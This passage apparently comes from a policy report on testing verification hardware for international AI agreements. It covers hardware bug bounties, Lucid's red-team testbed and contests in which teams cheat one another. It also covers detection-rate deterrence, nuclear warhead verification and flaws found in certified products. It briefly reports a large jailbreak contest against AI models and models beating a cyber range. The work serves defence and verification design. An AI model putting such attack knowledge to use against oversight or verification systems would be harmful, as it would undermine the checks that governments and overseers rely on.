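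More than 580 researchers spent over 13,000 hours on the attacks and found ten valid vulnerabilities, seven rated critical and three rated high on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual severity scale. The rewards offered ran to tens of thousands of dollars, according to the University of Michigan's *DARPA pitted 500+ hackers against this computer chip. The chip won* (2021).

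Most of the bug reports came from the open-ended challenge, not from the programs the organisers supplied. Most of the critical flaws arose from interactions between the hardware, its firmware and the operating system. These are the flaws that a requirement-by-requirement evaluation is most likely to miss. No laboratory worked alongside the contest for comparison, so the results don't prove that evaluators would have missed them.

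IEEE Spectrum's *Darpa Hacks Its Secure Hardware, Fends Off Most Attacks* reports that DARPA considered the contest a success because it showed the value of the designs and, through the ten flaws, where they needed work. The design teams repaired some flaws during the contest, and the attackers checked the repairs. DARPA's announcement reports four such repairs, while its page for the contest reports three. DARPA (2021) later released the testing platform as open source so that other designers could run similar trials on their processors.

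FETT had one large gap for AI verification. The attackers worked over the internet and never touched a chip, whereas a prover has the equipment in its own building.

In August 2024 Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, offered $10,000 to whoever could extract a secret from the permanent memory of its RP2350 microcontroller. The contest was meant to test attacks by people with physical access to the chip, which costs about a dollar, so anyone could buy several and ruin them. Nobody had won after a month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. In January 2025 it announced four successful attacks and paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security firm hired separately, found a fifth. All five required physical access. Most were fault attacks, which force a chip to make an error, and one read the memory with specialised laboratory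 equipment. Raspberry Pi fixed several of the weaknesses in a revised chip in 2025.

The RP2350 is far simpler than an AI accelerator, but a dishonest prover trying to forge attestations would face a task similar to the contestants'. The contest worked because samples were cheap. A verification tool built around a $30,000 processor will attract fewer volunteers unless somebody lends them the hardware.

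Apple's bounty for Private Cloud Compute is closer in subject to AI verification. Private Cloud Compute is a set of servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone, and an iPhone sends data only to a server that can attest that its software is listed in a public log. In October 2024 Apple published a security guide, the source code of some components and a virtual version of the server software that researchers could run on a Mac. It offered up to $1 million for a remote attack that ran arbitrary code with full privileges, and $250,000 for one that reached users' requests from outside the protected boundary. Researchers did not receive a server, so the bounty tests the software better than the physical protection. It also has no closing date, and unless Apple publishes a tally, outsiders cannot tell how many people have attempted an attack.

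### Lucid's testbed

Lucid's testbed applies the idea to AI verification. Its host, which Lucid does not name, is a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters for domestic users. The institute has agreed to let Lucid install verification devices on machines doing real work, so the red team will attack a system in use. The project is meant to last 18 months.

The first configuration adds equipment to two eight-chip H100 servers to support the claims about location, use and model. As Lucid Computing describes the design, a small control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware, gives the server an identity rooted in hardware and signs the power readings. Trusted execution environments in the processors attest to the software and the model. A programmable network card and a traffic shaper restrict and measure the data going in and out, without keeping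 a full copy. Another machine inside the cluster compares all these signals with a signed list of declared jobs, then issues a receipt linked to the previous ones, so that it is hard to remove or alter a receipt undetected.

The institute decides how to attack the system Lucid builds. Lucid does not review the test plan in advance, so it can't prepare the equipment for a known set of attacks. The plan includes attempts to forge attestations, falsify power readings, send data by hidden routes, swap firmware and physically tamper with the devices. Before testing starts, the two sides agree on publication rules that require publishing negative results. Besides the findings, Lucid promises to release the red team's method, the formats for job lists and receipts, installation guidance, and an open design that others can copy.

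The project has four acceptance targets, which are easier to pass than they look.

| Acceptance target | What a system could pass without showing |
|---|---|
| Estimates of computing work from power use are within 10 per cent of H100 benchmarks | That the estimates stay accurate when the operator disguises a job |
| The system detects an unauthorised move of the chips | How often it misses a move or raises a false alarm |
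| The system detects network traffic above approved limits | That traffic below the limits is harmless |
| Lucid repairs every vulnerability rated high or critical in the test cycle | That no lower-rated flaw would let a prover cheat |

The red team will attack the power readings, but the numerical target covers only accuracy against benchmarks, so a meter could meet it and still be easy to fool. The last target depends on severity ratings designed for ordinary IT systems. A flaw that lets the operator hide one job may get a moderate score because it does little damage to the server, even though it could invalidate the claim the verifier cares about. A better target would base severity on the claims and rate as critical any flaw that lets a false claim produce a valid receipt.

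The trial looks very independent in its test plan, and control of that plan is probably the most important safeguard. The targets are a weaker point because they appear in Lucid's own project plan, which does not attribute them to the institute, so the company may have chosen its own pass mark. Lucid also makes the repairs. This is normal, since the builder knows the system best, but the plan has no stated requirement that the red team attack the repaired version. The FETT attackers checked repairs during the contest, and the institute could do the same.

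Amodo calls the red team government-funded, but Lucid applies that description to the institute as a whole and doesn't state who pays for the attacks. Nexithon Technologies' investment blog post *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026, with some of the money meant for a dedicated verification cluster. It adds that the company rents out its own computing capacity together with the verification layer. Lucid could therefore lose customers over a published failure, which makes its advance promise to publish failures more valuable. The promise would be more valuable still if the institute could publish without Lucid's consent. Amodo writes that the red team publishes the results, while Lucid promises publication without stating which side will publish.

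No results had appeared by early December 2026. That is not a bad sign in an 18-month project, and a company that wanted quick publicity could have announced an easy pass by now. So far, the testbed is evidence that a builder will accept these terms, but it provides no evidence about whether the builder's tools work. Lucid says that the project can measure and limit leaks through side channels (unintended signals such as timing or power use) but cannot eliminate them, and that even a good result will not be a "treaty-grade verification stack".

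### Shared testbeds, prizes and a contest in cheating

One testbed can try only a few designs. In its August 2026 proposals, IFP wants the US government and industry to set up an AI Verification Consortium that would support many. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, would lead it jointly with industry. The consortium would decide which claims to verify and by what date, fund teams, and organise the hardware and contests they need. IFP argues that no organisation currently has a mandate to ensure the tools are ready in time.

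Philanthropists could run the consortium without any government, but IFP doubts that rival AI companies would cooperate closely enough unless the US government led it. IFP admits that American leadership could make other governments trust the resulting tools less, but accepts this because it thinks starting soon matters more than having every country join. This seems a reasonable choice for research, though a trial meant to persuade Beijing would need some role for Chinese testers or observers.

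The consortium would first supply attackers with shared testbeds. AI companies and large cloud providers would donate chips and servers, and teams from government, industry and nonprofits could build prototypes on them, tamper with them and break them. The teams would not have to pay for expensive hardware that may not survive the test, an obstacle the RP2350 contest never faced.

Small prizes come next, for problems that the organisers can specify completely. Entrants would receive no hardware or money in advance, so the organisers would not need to choose among them and would pay only for a solution. IFP's first example is working out from power use, temperature and similar readings whether a data centre is training a model or running one. Its second is speeding up zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model, but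 are still too slow for the largest models. The industry-funded ZPrize contests, which paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography, are an encouraging precedent for the second. Average speed gains ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with a gain of 150 times in one category, and all the entries are open source.

ZPrize worked partly because speed is easy to score, whereas resistance to cheating is harder. IFP notes that telling training from inference may be trivial when nobody is trying to hide the difference, so it wants the first prize to reward methods that resist tampering. Testing those methods requires someone to do the tampering. If the organisers prepare a fixed set of disguised workloads, entrants will learn to recognise that set, and the winning method may fail against a new disguise.

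IFP's grand challenge would address this by having the contestants try to cheat one another. National AI institutes, companies and other teams would propose verification systems, and judges would choose the most promising. Each chosen team would receive a small cluster, drawing less than a megawatt, to run real AI work. The teams would then make mock agreements, such as promising to run only inference or not to use a particular model. One set of prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without being caught, and another to teams that proved someone else had broken one.

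This is the most realistic of the proposals, because it tests whole systems and pays skilled people to defeat them. It also records how well the defenders noticed attacks, which bug bounties rarely do. But the organisers would need to handle accusations carefully. Contestants know that their rivals have been offered money to cheat, so they will suspect everyone, whereas a treaty might go years without a violation. A detector that raises ten false alarms for each real one could therefore win a contest but wreck an agreement if used to enforce it. IFP's demand for proof helps, but the organisers should also score false accusations and include rounds in which some teams are secretly paid to comply.

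IFP lists two blind spots in this kind of contest. A live red team probably won't discover that an opponent could blackmail an employee or hide a back door in a component at the factory, since contestants are unlikely to do either. IFP would therefore have the judges look for such weaknesses on paper before the contest starts. It also doesn't expect any mock competition to match what the best state attackers would do to a real agreement, and it wants intelligence agencies to attack a later, full-scale pilot.

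IFP adds that Lucid and others are developing the grand challenge idea. If Lucid also enters a system, somebody else should write the rules.

### What an unsuccessful attack shows

The main objection to open trials is that a device may go unbroken only because no skilled attacker tried to break it. Organisers don't know who stayed away, and those who took part may have given up after a few hours. An attacker who works for a government has no reason to report a flaw worth more than the prize. The makers of an unbroken device can still advertise it as secure.

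The RP2350 contest shows that an early lack of successful attacks can be misleading. If Raspberry Pi had closed the contest after the first month, it could have announced that hackers worldwide had failed to extract the secret. By January, after it had extended the time and raised the prize, it knew of five ways to extract the secret from the same chip.

In the FETT contest, no attack succeeded against the University of Michigan's Morpheus processor, and the university wrote that the "unhackable" chip had lived up to its name. According to the university, the attackers had four designs to choose from. If all four were equally weak and received the same attention, and the ten flaws fell among them at random, the chance that at least one design would have none is about 22 per cent. Morpheus may well be better than the others, but one clean result among four is only modest evidence of that,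 and no evidence that the chip is unhackable.

A trial that finds no flaws is more informative when the organisers record how many hours the attackers spent. If attackers find flaws at a steady rate of λ per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/T. So 3,000 hours without a flaw are good evidence that attackers of that kind, with that equipment, would find fewer than one per 1,000 hours. Attackers in DARPA's FETT contest found about one per 1,300 hours. Supporting a claim that a product is ten times harder to break than the FETT average would take nearly 40,000 hours without a flaw, roughly three times the contest's total.

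Total hours can also hide how shallow the attempts were. FETT's 13,000 hours average about 22 per person, less than three working days, though a few people probably did much more. Hundreds of short attempts may all try the same things, and they are no substitute for one specialist who spends six months learning the device. A useful record would therefore list the attackers' experience, equipment and access to design documents, along with how long the most persistent of them worked and what they tried.

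Contests that test AI models already publish some results of this kind. A month-long challenge run with the UK's AI Security Institute drew 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and produced 62,000 successful breaks, with $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan (2025), the company that hosted it. About one attempt in 29 succeeded, and because the total includes failed attempts, readers can judge how hard the models were to break. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such contests as a unique way to assess AI systems under pressure from attackers. Attempts are easier to count in these contests than in hardware trials because each one is a message that the platform can log. A single attempt on a tamper-proof enclosure may take weeks of preparation and destroy the sample, so hours and samples are better units for hardware.

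Organisers can also measure how thorough the testers are by planting s known flaws in the system without telling the red team where they are. If the testers find m of the planted flaws and n others, and if both kinds are equally hard to find, the system originally had about n × s/m unplanted flaws. For example, a team that finds eight out of ten planted flaws and four others has probably missed one. If a team finds only two of the ten, its failure to find other flaws is weak evidence that the system has none.

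The method's weak point is its assumption that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. People plant the kinds of flaws they can imagine, and an open trial is meant to find the others. A high score on planted flaws therefore shows that the testers were competent and attentive, but the estimate of how many real flaws they missed is likely to be too low. The planted flaws must also be removed before anyone installs the product, and the red team should confirm that they have been.

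Paying attackers for their time addresses a different problem, which is that a bounty gives good attackers the least reason to work on the best products. Suppose an expert thinks that winning a $20,000 prize would take 500 hours, with a 10 per cent chance of success. The expected pay is $4 an hour, so the expert will look for an easier target. A strong device may then attract only beginners, and its clean record will look the same as that of a weak device that no one attacked. If the sponsor pays a daily rate, experts are paid even if they fail, and the sponsor can require them to report every approach they abandoned. Raspberry Pi combined a public prize with a hired firm, which seems the sensible model. The prize brings in methods that the sponsor would not have thought to buy, and the contract guarantees that someone competent has spent serious time on the device.

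AI is increasing how much an attacker can do in an hour. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for measuring hacking skill. A verification tool that survived 3,000 hours of human attack in 2025 could face the equivalent in a weekend, at least for attacks on software. Physical attacks have changed less, because someone still has to open the device. Trials should let attackers use the best models available and record which ones they used.

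With these measures in place, an organiser could publish a statement like this: "Six specialists with the full design documents and twelve sample taps worked for 4,000 paid hours, using current AI models. They found nine of ten planted flaws and two unplanted ones. After the maker repaired those two, they could not defeat the tap again." A verifier would learn much more about the attackers from this statement than from a Common Criteria certificate, but less about which requirements the tap meets. It would still have to judge whether its own adversary could afford more than six specialists.

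## The case for each government testing the equipment itself

A report that six specialists could not defeat a tap reassures a government that trusts the people who wrote it, but rival governments rarely trust each other's laboratories or contest organisers. Each government could instead have its own staff attack the equipment before relying on it, and treat everyone else's results as hints about where to look for weaknesses.

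A government can put pressure on any laboratory in its country. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A Chinese official deciding whether to allow an American-certified tap in a data centre would have to take this speculation into account even if it is wrong. Another American certificate would not help, because the official's doubts are about the certifier.

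The most capable attackers also work for governments. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) consider a country that must let foreign inspectors measure its nuclear weapons. They assume the country can get past most seals, locks and passwords without leaving a trace, because it has a state's resources, a reason to cheat, and time alone with the inspectors' instruments. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect the same kind of opponent in AI agreements and warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against it.

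A verifier might face a chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud company and the customer all cooperating against it. Few commercial testers have dealt with such opponents. Many of the computer security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) said the problem was unlike the threats they normally plan for. Intelligence agencies do plan for such opponents, and they can try methods they would never show to a contractor or use in a public contest.

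Governments would probably insist on testing the equipment themselves, whatever a treaty said about laboratories. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* already requires both the host and the inspecting country to confirm, before any equipment is used, that it can do the agreed tasks and nothing else. The practical question is therefore how to organise this testing well.

### Should rivals try to share a trusted chip?

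Baker and colleagues propose starting with pilot projects, then "world-class red teaming", then mass production. The red team could come from intelligence agencies or from an international competition run by NIST. They put red teaming after the pilots because the best attackers have little time and shouldn't spend it on half-finished prototypes. Mass production comes last because precise verification might need a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices. IFP's plan, which includes a grand challenge, follows much the same order.

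Researchers disagree about what the governments would be testing. Aarne and Petrie want rival states to agree eventually on a security processor that sits beside each AI chip and produces claims about the chip's use that others can check. They doubt that a commercial design would be secure enough, since chipmakers rush products to market and buyers judge security poorly. An international team could instead review an existing design or start a new one, and its members would have to justify every choice to partners who suspected a back door. If the states distrust each other too much for that, two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the two outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting the part that compares the outputs by putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's.

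*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway with no shared processor. The gateway sits where traffic enters and leaves a data centre. The verifier's processors compute digital fingerprints of all the traffic and send out only the fingerprints. The prover keeps the data, and if the verifier later challenges a fingerprint, the prover must produce the matching data inside a secure facility.

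The prover worries that the verifier's processors will send out more than fingerprints. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre and contains no electronics, therefore gives the prover a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The prover recomputes the fingerprints and confirms that nothing else was sent. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, keeps the prover from interfering with the verifier's line. The gateway also uses random numbers to overwrite parts of the traffic that could hide a message. The two sides generate these numbers together with a coin-flip protocol so that neither can choose them.

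The two designs would give government testers different jobs. With a shared processor, both governments must be convinced that the same chip contains nothing hidden. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance of this against a highly capable adversary. With the gateway, each government tests processors that it chose and whose supply chain it can watch, and the two sides jointly inspect only the simple optical parts.

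The gateway looks like the better option for the next few years, but it still requires shared trust. Somebody must watch the building to make sure no cable or radio link bypasses the device, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others. They also leave open how the secure facility would rerun the prover's work. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

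### Covert adversaries and detection rates

A government that has signed an agreement may lose the agreement, its reputation or more if it is caught cheating, whereas security tests usually assume an attacker who has nothing to lose from a failed attempt. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) uses the term "covert adversary" for a party that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it, and mentions diplomacy as one setting where such parties are found.

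Their definition uses a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor, ε. If some way of cheating would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least εp. Because the definition allows cheating to succeed sometimes, the protections can be much more efficient. In one of their protocols, a party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other party opens all but one to check them and then uses the last, so cheating is more likely to be caught when there are more copies.

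Aumann and Lindell expect a cheater to weigh the risk against the benefit. In the simplest version, where a cheater keeps the gain even after discovery, cheating does not pay if

chance of detection × penalty > gain.

Suppose a government values a secret training run at 10 units and would lose 50 if caught. A detection chance above 20 per cent is enough to deter it. If being caught would also make it lose the 10 units, 17 per cent is enough.

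Suppose a red team tries 100 times to hide a job from a verification system, and the system catches 30 of the attempts. A tester who could report only pass or fail would have to fail the system. Yet a 30 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter the government in the example. Deterring a government that valued the secret run at 40 units would take more than 80 per cent. The tester can't know these stakes, and the governments probably won't discuss them. If the report gives both the detection rate and the verdict, each government can privately compare the rate with the stakes.

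The number of attempts matters too. Three catches in ten is also 30 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, so we can't tell whether it is above or below the 20 per cent threshold. With 30 catches in 100, the range narrows to between 21 and 40 per cent.

A detection rate averaged over different attacks can be badly misleading. If a device always catches nine kinds of attack and never catches a tenth, its average is 90 per cent, but a government that can rehearse on a copy of the device will choose the tenth. Aumann and Lindell's factor is a minimum over every strategy the cheater might use. A test report should likewise give the lowest detection rate the team found for any kind of attack, along with the number of attempts behind it.

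Repeated cheating is more likely to be caught, provided each attempt carries a fresh risk of detection. A 5 per cent chance of detection each month adds up to about 46 per cent over a year. Random sampling has a similar effect. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges will expose a prover who misreports one record in a thousand with 96 per cent probability. This assumes that the check recognises every false record it examines. If it recognises each one only half the time, independently, the probability drops to about 80 per cent. If instead there is a 50 per cent chance that a single undiscovered flaw hides all the false records, it drops to 48 per cent. A red team can find out which case applies, which can't be calculated from the sampling formula.

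Test reports also need to include a false-alarm rate. If a check wrongly fails one honest record in a thousand, an audit of 3,200 challenges will produce about three false alarms, and a cheater can then blame a real alarm on a faulty device. This lowers the expected penalty for cheating and so weakens deterrence. Vavrek and colleagues faced the same trade-off with radiation detectors, where a lower alarm threshold catches more tampering but causes more false alarms.

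No realistic detection rate would deter a government that expected a secret training run to give it a decisive lead before anyone could respond. The deterrence model also provides little reassurance about leaks from the prover's side, because catching the thief does not undo the theft of an AI model.

### Certification and authentication of nuclear equipment

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a closely related problem since the 1990s. They want instruments that can confirm an object is a warhead without revealing how it is built. The host, whose weapons the inspectors are checking, corresponds to the prover, and the inspectors correspond to the verifier.

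Arms controllers use "certification" differently from product-security laboratories. Vavrek and colleagues explain that in arms control, certification is how the host becomes confident that an instrument is safe to use near weapons and neither stores nor transmits secrets. Authentication is how the inspector becomes confident that the instrument works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. For a network tap, the prover would certify that no model weights leak, and the verifier would authenticate the record of traffic.

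The two processes conflict because a host that examines an instrument for leaks can also alter it. New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic weapons that expired in February 2026, handled this conflict with modest measures. Inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination with the inspectors present, and stored it between uses. To authenticate it, the inspectors mostly checked that the neutron detectors responded to a test source, and did little or no testing of the software for tampering. These limited checks were acceptable because the instruments only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear.

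Confirming that an object is a warhead takes far more revealing measurements. The usual solution is an information barrier, which Tolk (2007) defines as technology and procedures that keep classified information from the inspectors while assuring them that the result is accurate. In a typical design, the instrument takes the sensitive measurement internally and displays only "yes" or "no". Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that this shifts the problem from examining the warhead to trusting the barrier. The inspectors have to be sure that the barrier has no hidden function that falsifies the answer, and the host has to be sure that it has none that leaks the data.

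### Tests by Britain, Norway and the United States

Britain and Norway began building an information barrier in 2007, in the first collaboration of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the result, a battery-powered box made from commercial electronics. It measures the gamma rays from a plutonium sample and shows whether the ratio of two isotopes is above an agreed threshold. The team tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. They used the results to estimate its false-positive and false-negative rates. They also wrote the software twice, in a high-level and a low-level language, to see which version would be easier to authenticate.

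After eight years, the British and Norwegian governments still described the box as a research tool and said using it in practice would be challenging. Delegates from 13 other countries at a 2011 workshop widely agreed that systems both sides could trust still needed "major technological development". One reason had emerged in a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the British hosts would not explain how the weapon containers were built, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge how well a seal or a detector would work on them. Testers of a network tap would face the same problem if a cloud company refused to disclose its wiring.

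Britain and the United States could go further because a 1958 agreement lets them exchange nuclear secrets. From 2000 to 2015 they tested verification methods together, some on real warheads, knowing that a method that failed to protect a secret would reveal it only to an ally. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (2017) concluded that monitoring warheads was technically feasible, that testing in working facilities was essential, and that gaps remained in chain of custody and in authenticating data.

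Even these allies had trouble with the procedures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes confusion and friction in their 2010–2011 dismantlement exercise. The monitoring side had not expected to have to justify its authentication tasks to the host. Rivals would need to agree in advance on what each side may do to the equipment without giving reasons.

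### Who has the equipment last?

Both sides want to be the last to handle an instrument before it goes into use. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, propose a way round this:

1. The two sides design the instrument together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors choose one copy at random to use, and one or more to take home and dismantle. Any others stay under joint seal as spares.
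4. The two sides test the chosen copy together, then use it.

The host knows that every copy has passed its examination, and the inspectors can take their own copies apart without spoiling the one in use. Aumann and Lindell's protocol uses the same idea, opening all but one of the scrambled copies.

Suppose there are ten copies. One goes into use, the inspectors take five home to examine, and the other four sit in storage. If the host has altered one copy, there is a 10 per cent chance that it goes into use and a 50 per cent chance that the inspectors examine it. Altering two copies does not help the host, because the chance of using an altered copy without discovery falls to about 9 per cent and the chance of discovery rises to 78 per cent.

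These figures hold only if the inspectors' laboratory always recognises an altered copy and nobody can touch the chosen copy after the selection. MacArthur and colleagues admit that random selection can be cumbersome and expensive, and that much of the difficulty lies in keeping custody of every copy. Spare copies may be more affordable for AI verification, because Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively cheap parts.

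### What nuclear researchers could not solve

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began working together on verifying classified weapons material in 1996. Almost three decades later, Vavrek and colleagues wrote that "authentication remains an open problem in arms control". The main reason, given by Kowitt and colleagues, is that no current inspection method can show that a modern digital chip contains no undeclared logic. Such a chip has millions of transistors, each far too small for X-ray imaging.

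Some researchers have responded by going back to older technology. One proposal uses computers from the 1980s, whose chips are coarse enough to inspect. Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier without digital chips, using about 500 ordinary parts such as resistors and transistors. It counts the neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the parts carry the sensitive signal, and inspectors can X-ray or cut open any of them. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for genuine and fake warhead components respectively.

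They acknowledge that someone could still substitute a doctored part in the factory or during shipping, and that the detector, power supply and cables around the circuit need checking too. They do not define a certification procedure.

Vavrek and colleagues tried a different approach that tests a whole instrument without opening it. Before handing the instrument over, the inspectors run it through a secret series of random settings and record its output. When it comes back, they repeat the series and look for differences larger than chance would explain. The method detected both kinds of tampering the team tried on a gamma-ray detector, though the team described these as relatively simple.

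The nuclear record supports Cankaya and colleagues in the dispute over shared chips. Nobody could build a network tap from 500 resistors and transistors, because a fast data-centre link carries millions of packets a second. But both sides can inspect a splitter much as they would inspect one of Kowitt's parts, and each can keep the complicated electronics under its own control. Aarne and Petrie might reply that nuclear researchers never had an AI company's chip budget or today's open-source security designs. That is a fair argument for continuing the research, but not for delaying an agreement until the results are in.

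### Secrecy, smaller states and third parties

Intelligence agencies that test the equipment may not disclose the flaws they find. A government has a strong reason to repair a flaw in the processors it relies on as verifier, because the flaw would let the other side cheat. But if it finds a flaw in the other side's processors, or in a design that both sides use, it may prefer to keep the flaw secret so that it can cheat. This is another argument against a shared chip.

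A government gains less by keeping a flaw secret when other governments are testing the same design. If two others each have an independent 50% chance of finding a given flaw, a government that has found it has only a 25% chance of being the only one that knows. The real figure may be lower, since agencies with similarly trained staff and similar methods tend to find the same flaws.

Few countries have an agency that could test the equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. Aarne and Petrie make a similar argument for devices with a processor from each bloc, which outsiders could trust as long as the blocs did not collude. Both arguments fail if the two powers find it convenient to ignore each other's violations.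 Norway's example is more encouraging, because a country without nuclear weapons helped to design and test the instrument and did not have to rely on Britain's assurances.

Secret tests also do little to convince anyone else. If the United States announced that its experts had caught a Chinese data centre running undeclared work, Brazil could not tell whether to believe it. Baker and colleagues list this as a weakness of relying on national intelligence, because third parties struggle to check the findings. They think provers may more easily trust an independent verifier to act in good faith, but such a verifier would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence. Norway and the United Kingdom expected the wider world to trust procedures that many countries had helped develop more than a strictly bilateral process.

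Joint tests can supply some of this public evidence. Teams from both sides, with observers from other countries, would attack the equipment under agreed rules and publish the detection and false-alarm rates. The teams could work on a cluster running openly available models so that a failure would leak nothing valuable, just as the British and Norwegians used surrogate materials before moving to plutonium. The two sides already have some technical common ground. Kowitt and colleagues note that researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy have built on the same line of warhead-verification work as they did.

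Neither side would bring its best attacks to a joint test, because using them would reveal them. National teams would therefore have to repeat the testing in private, on copies chosen at random from the same batch, and tell the other side only whether they accept the equipment. A government that rejected it would not have to explain how it broke the device, but could expect some suspicion that it was stalling.

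## Whether certification finds the flaws that matter: products broken after certification

Tests by laboratories, contest organisers and government teams may all miss the flaws a real attacker would use. Only laboratory certification has a public record long enough to check this. Governments publish their Common Criteria certificates, and researchers have been breaking certified products for many years, so we can count how many products were broken after certification and ask why.

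### How many certified products had known flaws

Janovsky and colleagues built a program that compares the public documents for Common Criteria certificates with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of security flaws that lists affected products by maker, name and version. It accepts a match if the maker is identical, the version numbers agree and the names are similar enough. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 matched certificates by hand and found that 89 per cent of the matches were correct.

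The program linked 88 of the 1,631 active certificates and 274 of the 3,725 archived ones to at least one known flaw, or about 5 and 7 per cent. The true rates are probably higher, because only 684 of the certificates, or 13 per cent, matched any product in the database. Of those 684, 362 had a flaw, but a product usually enters the database when somebody reports a flaw in it, so that share of about half can't be applied to all certified products. The database has no evidence on whether the products behind the other 87 per cent of certificates are flawed.

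The largest gap is smartcards, which account for about a third of all certificates. The smartcard industry rarely reports flaws through the public database, and the program found only two there, affecting 23 certificates. Janovsky and colleagues therefore left smartcards out of the rest of their analysis, so their statistics mostly describe products such as firewalls and operating systems and omit the products that laboratories test most deeply.

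About 59 per cent of the flaws became public after the product's certification date, and critics usually quote this figure. The other 41 per cent, which were already public by then, are more awkward for the laboratories, because evaluators are supposed to search public sources for known flaws before a product passes. Some of these flaws were probably harmless because the maker had already patched them, but the published documents don't record which patches had been applied. At least one product was certified with three publicly known flaws that its maker didn't repair until three years later.

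The program also counts flaws in parts of the product that the security target excluded. This is fair to the buyer, who installs the whole product, but not to the evaluators, who never examined those parts.

The study has no comparison group of similar uncertified products, so it can't show whether certified products are safer. Certified products mostly suffer from memory errors, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information. Janovsky and colleagues compared the kinds of flaw with those in open-source software, and found that the eight most common there are all among the fifteen most common in certified products. Certification evidently hasn't eliminated any of these familiar kinds of mistake, though it may have made them rarer.

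### Do stricter evaluations help?

Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products that passed stricter evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws while their certificates were valid. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near −1 would mean that products with stricter evaluations nearly always had fewer or milder flaws, and a value near 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

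| Strictness of | Correlation with number of flaws | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| The overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| The vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| The description of the product's interfaces | −0.06 | −0.24 |

Products certified under stricter requirements tend to have less severe flaws, but hardly fewer of them. An optimistic interpretation is that evaluators catch the worst mistakes and miss the small ones. But the correlation between strictness and severity is −0.34, which accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in the rankings, and it may have other causes. Makers who pay for a strict evaluation may be more careful to begin with, and their products may be simpler.

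The severity scores are also a poor guide for AI verification. The standard scale gives a lower score to a flaw that requires physical access, because few attackers can physically reach a company's firewall. A prover has physical access because it owns the building, so a flaw rated mild in this study could let it defeat a network tap.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Statistics can't explain why evaluators missed a particular flaw. The two best-documented cases both concern cryptographic software from Infineon, a German maker of security chips.

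An RSA key pair is built from two large prime numbers, and Infineon used a shortcut to find them quickly. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that the shortcut gave the primes a recognisable structure, so an attacker could work out the private key from the public key without touching the chip. Breaking one key would cost at most $76 at an older key length and about $40,000 at the length in common use. Products certified to EAL5+ and FIPS 140-2 had contained the flaw since at least 2012.

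Germany's BSI had certified Infineon's RSA key generation function, and nobody discovered a mathematical weakness during certification, according to the company's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*. After the researchers reported the weakness in February 2017, Infineon developed a replacement with them, its customers and the German certification body, and submitted it for certification. Estonia's government heard about the weakness late, and the country decided to update the certificates on 760,000 identity cards, according to CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017).

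Nemec and colleagues had neither the source code nor a laboratory for attacking chips. They collected many keys generated by smartcards and noticed that the keys were less random than they should have been. The laboratories could have collected the same keys, but their procedures did not include a check for this pattern. Anyone can now test a key for it with a free tool.

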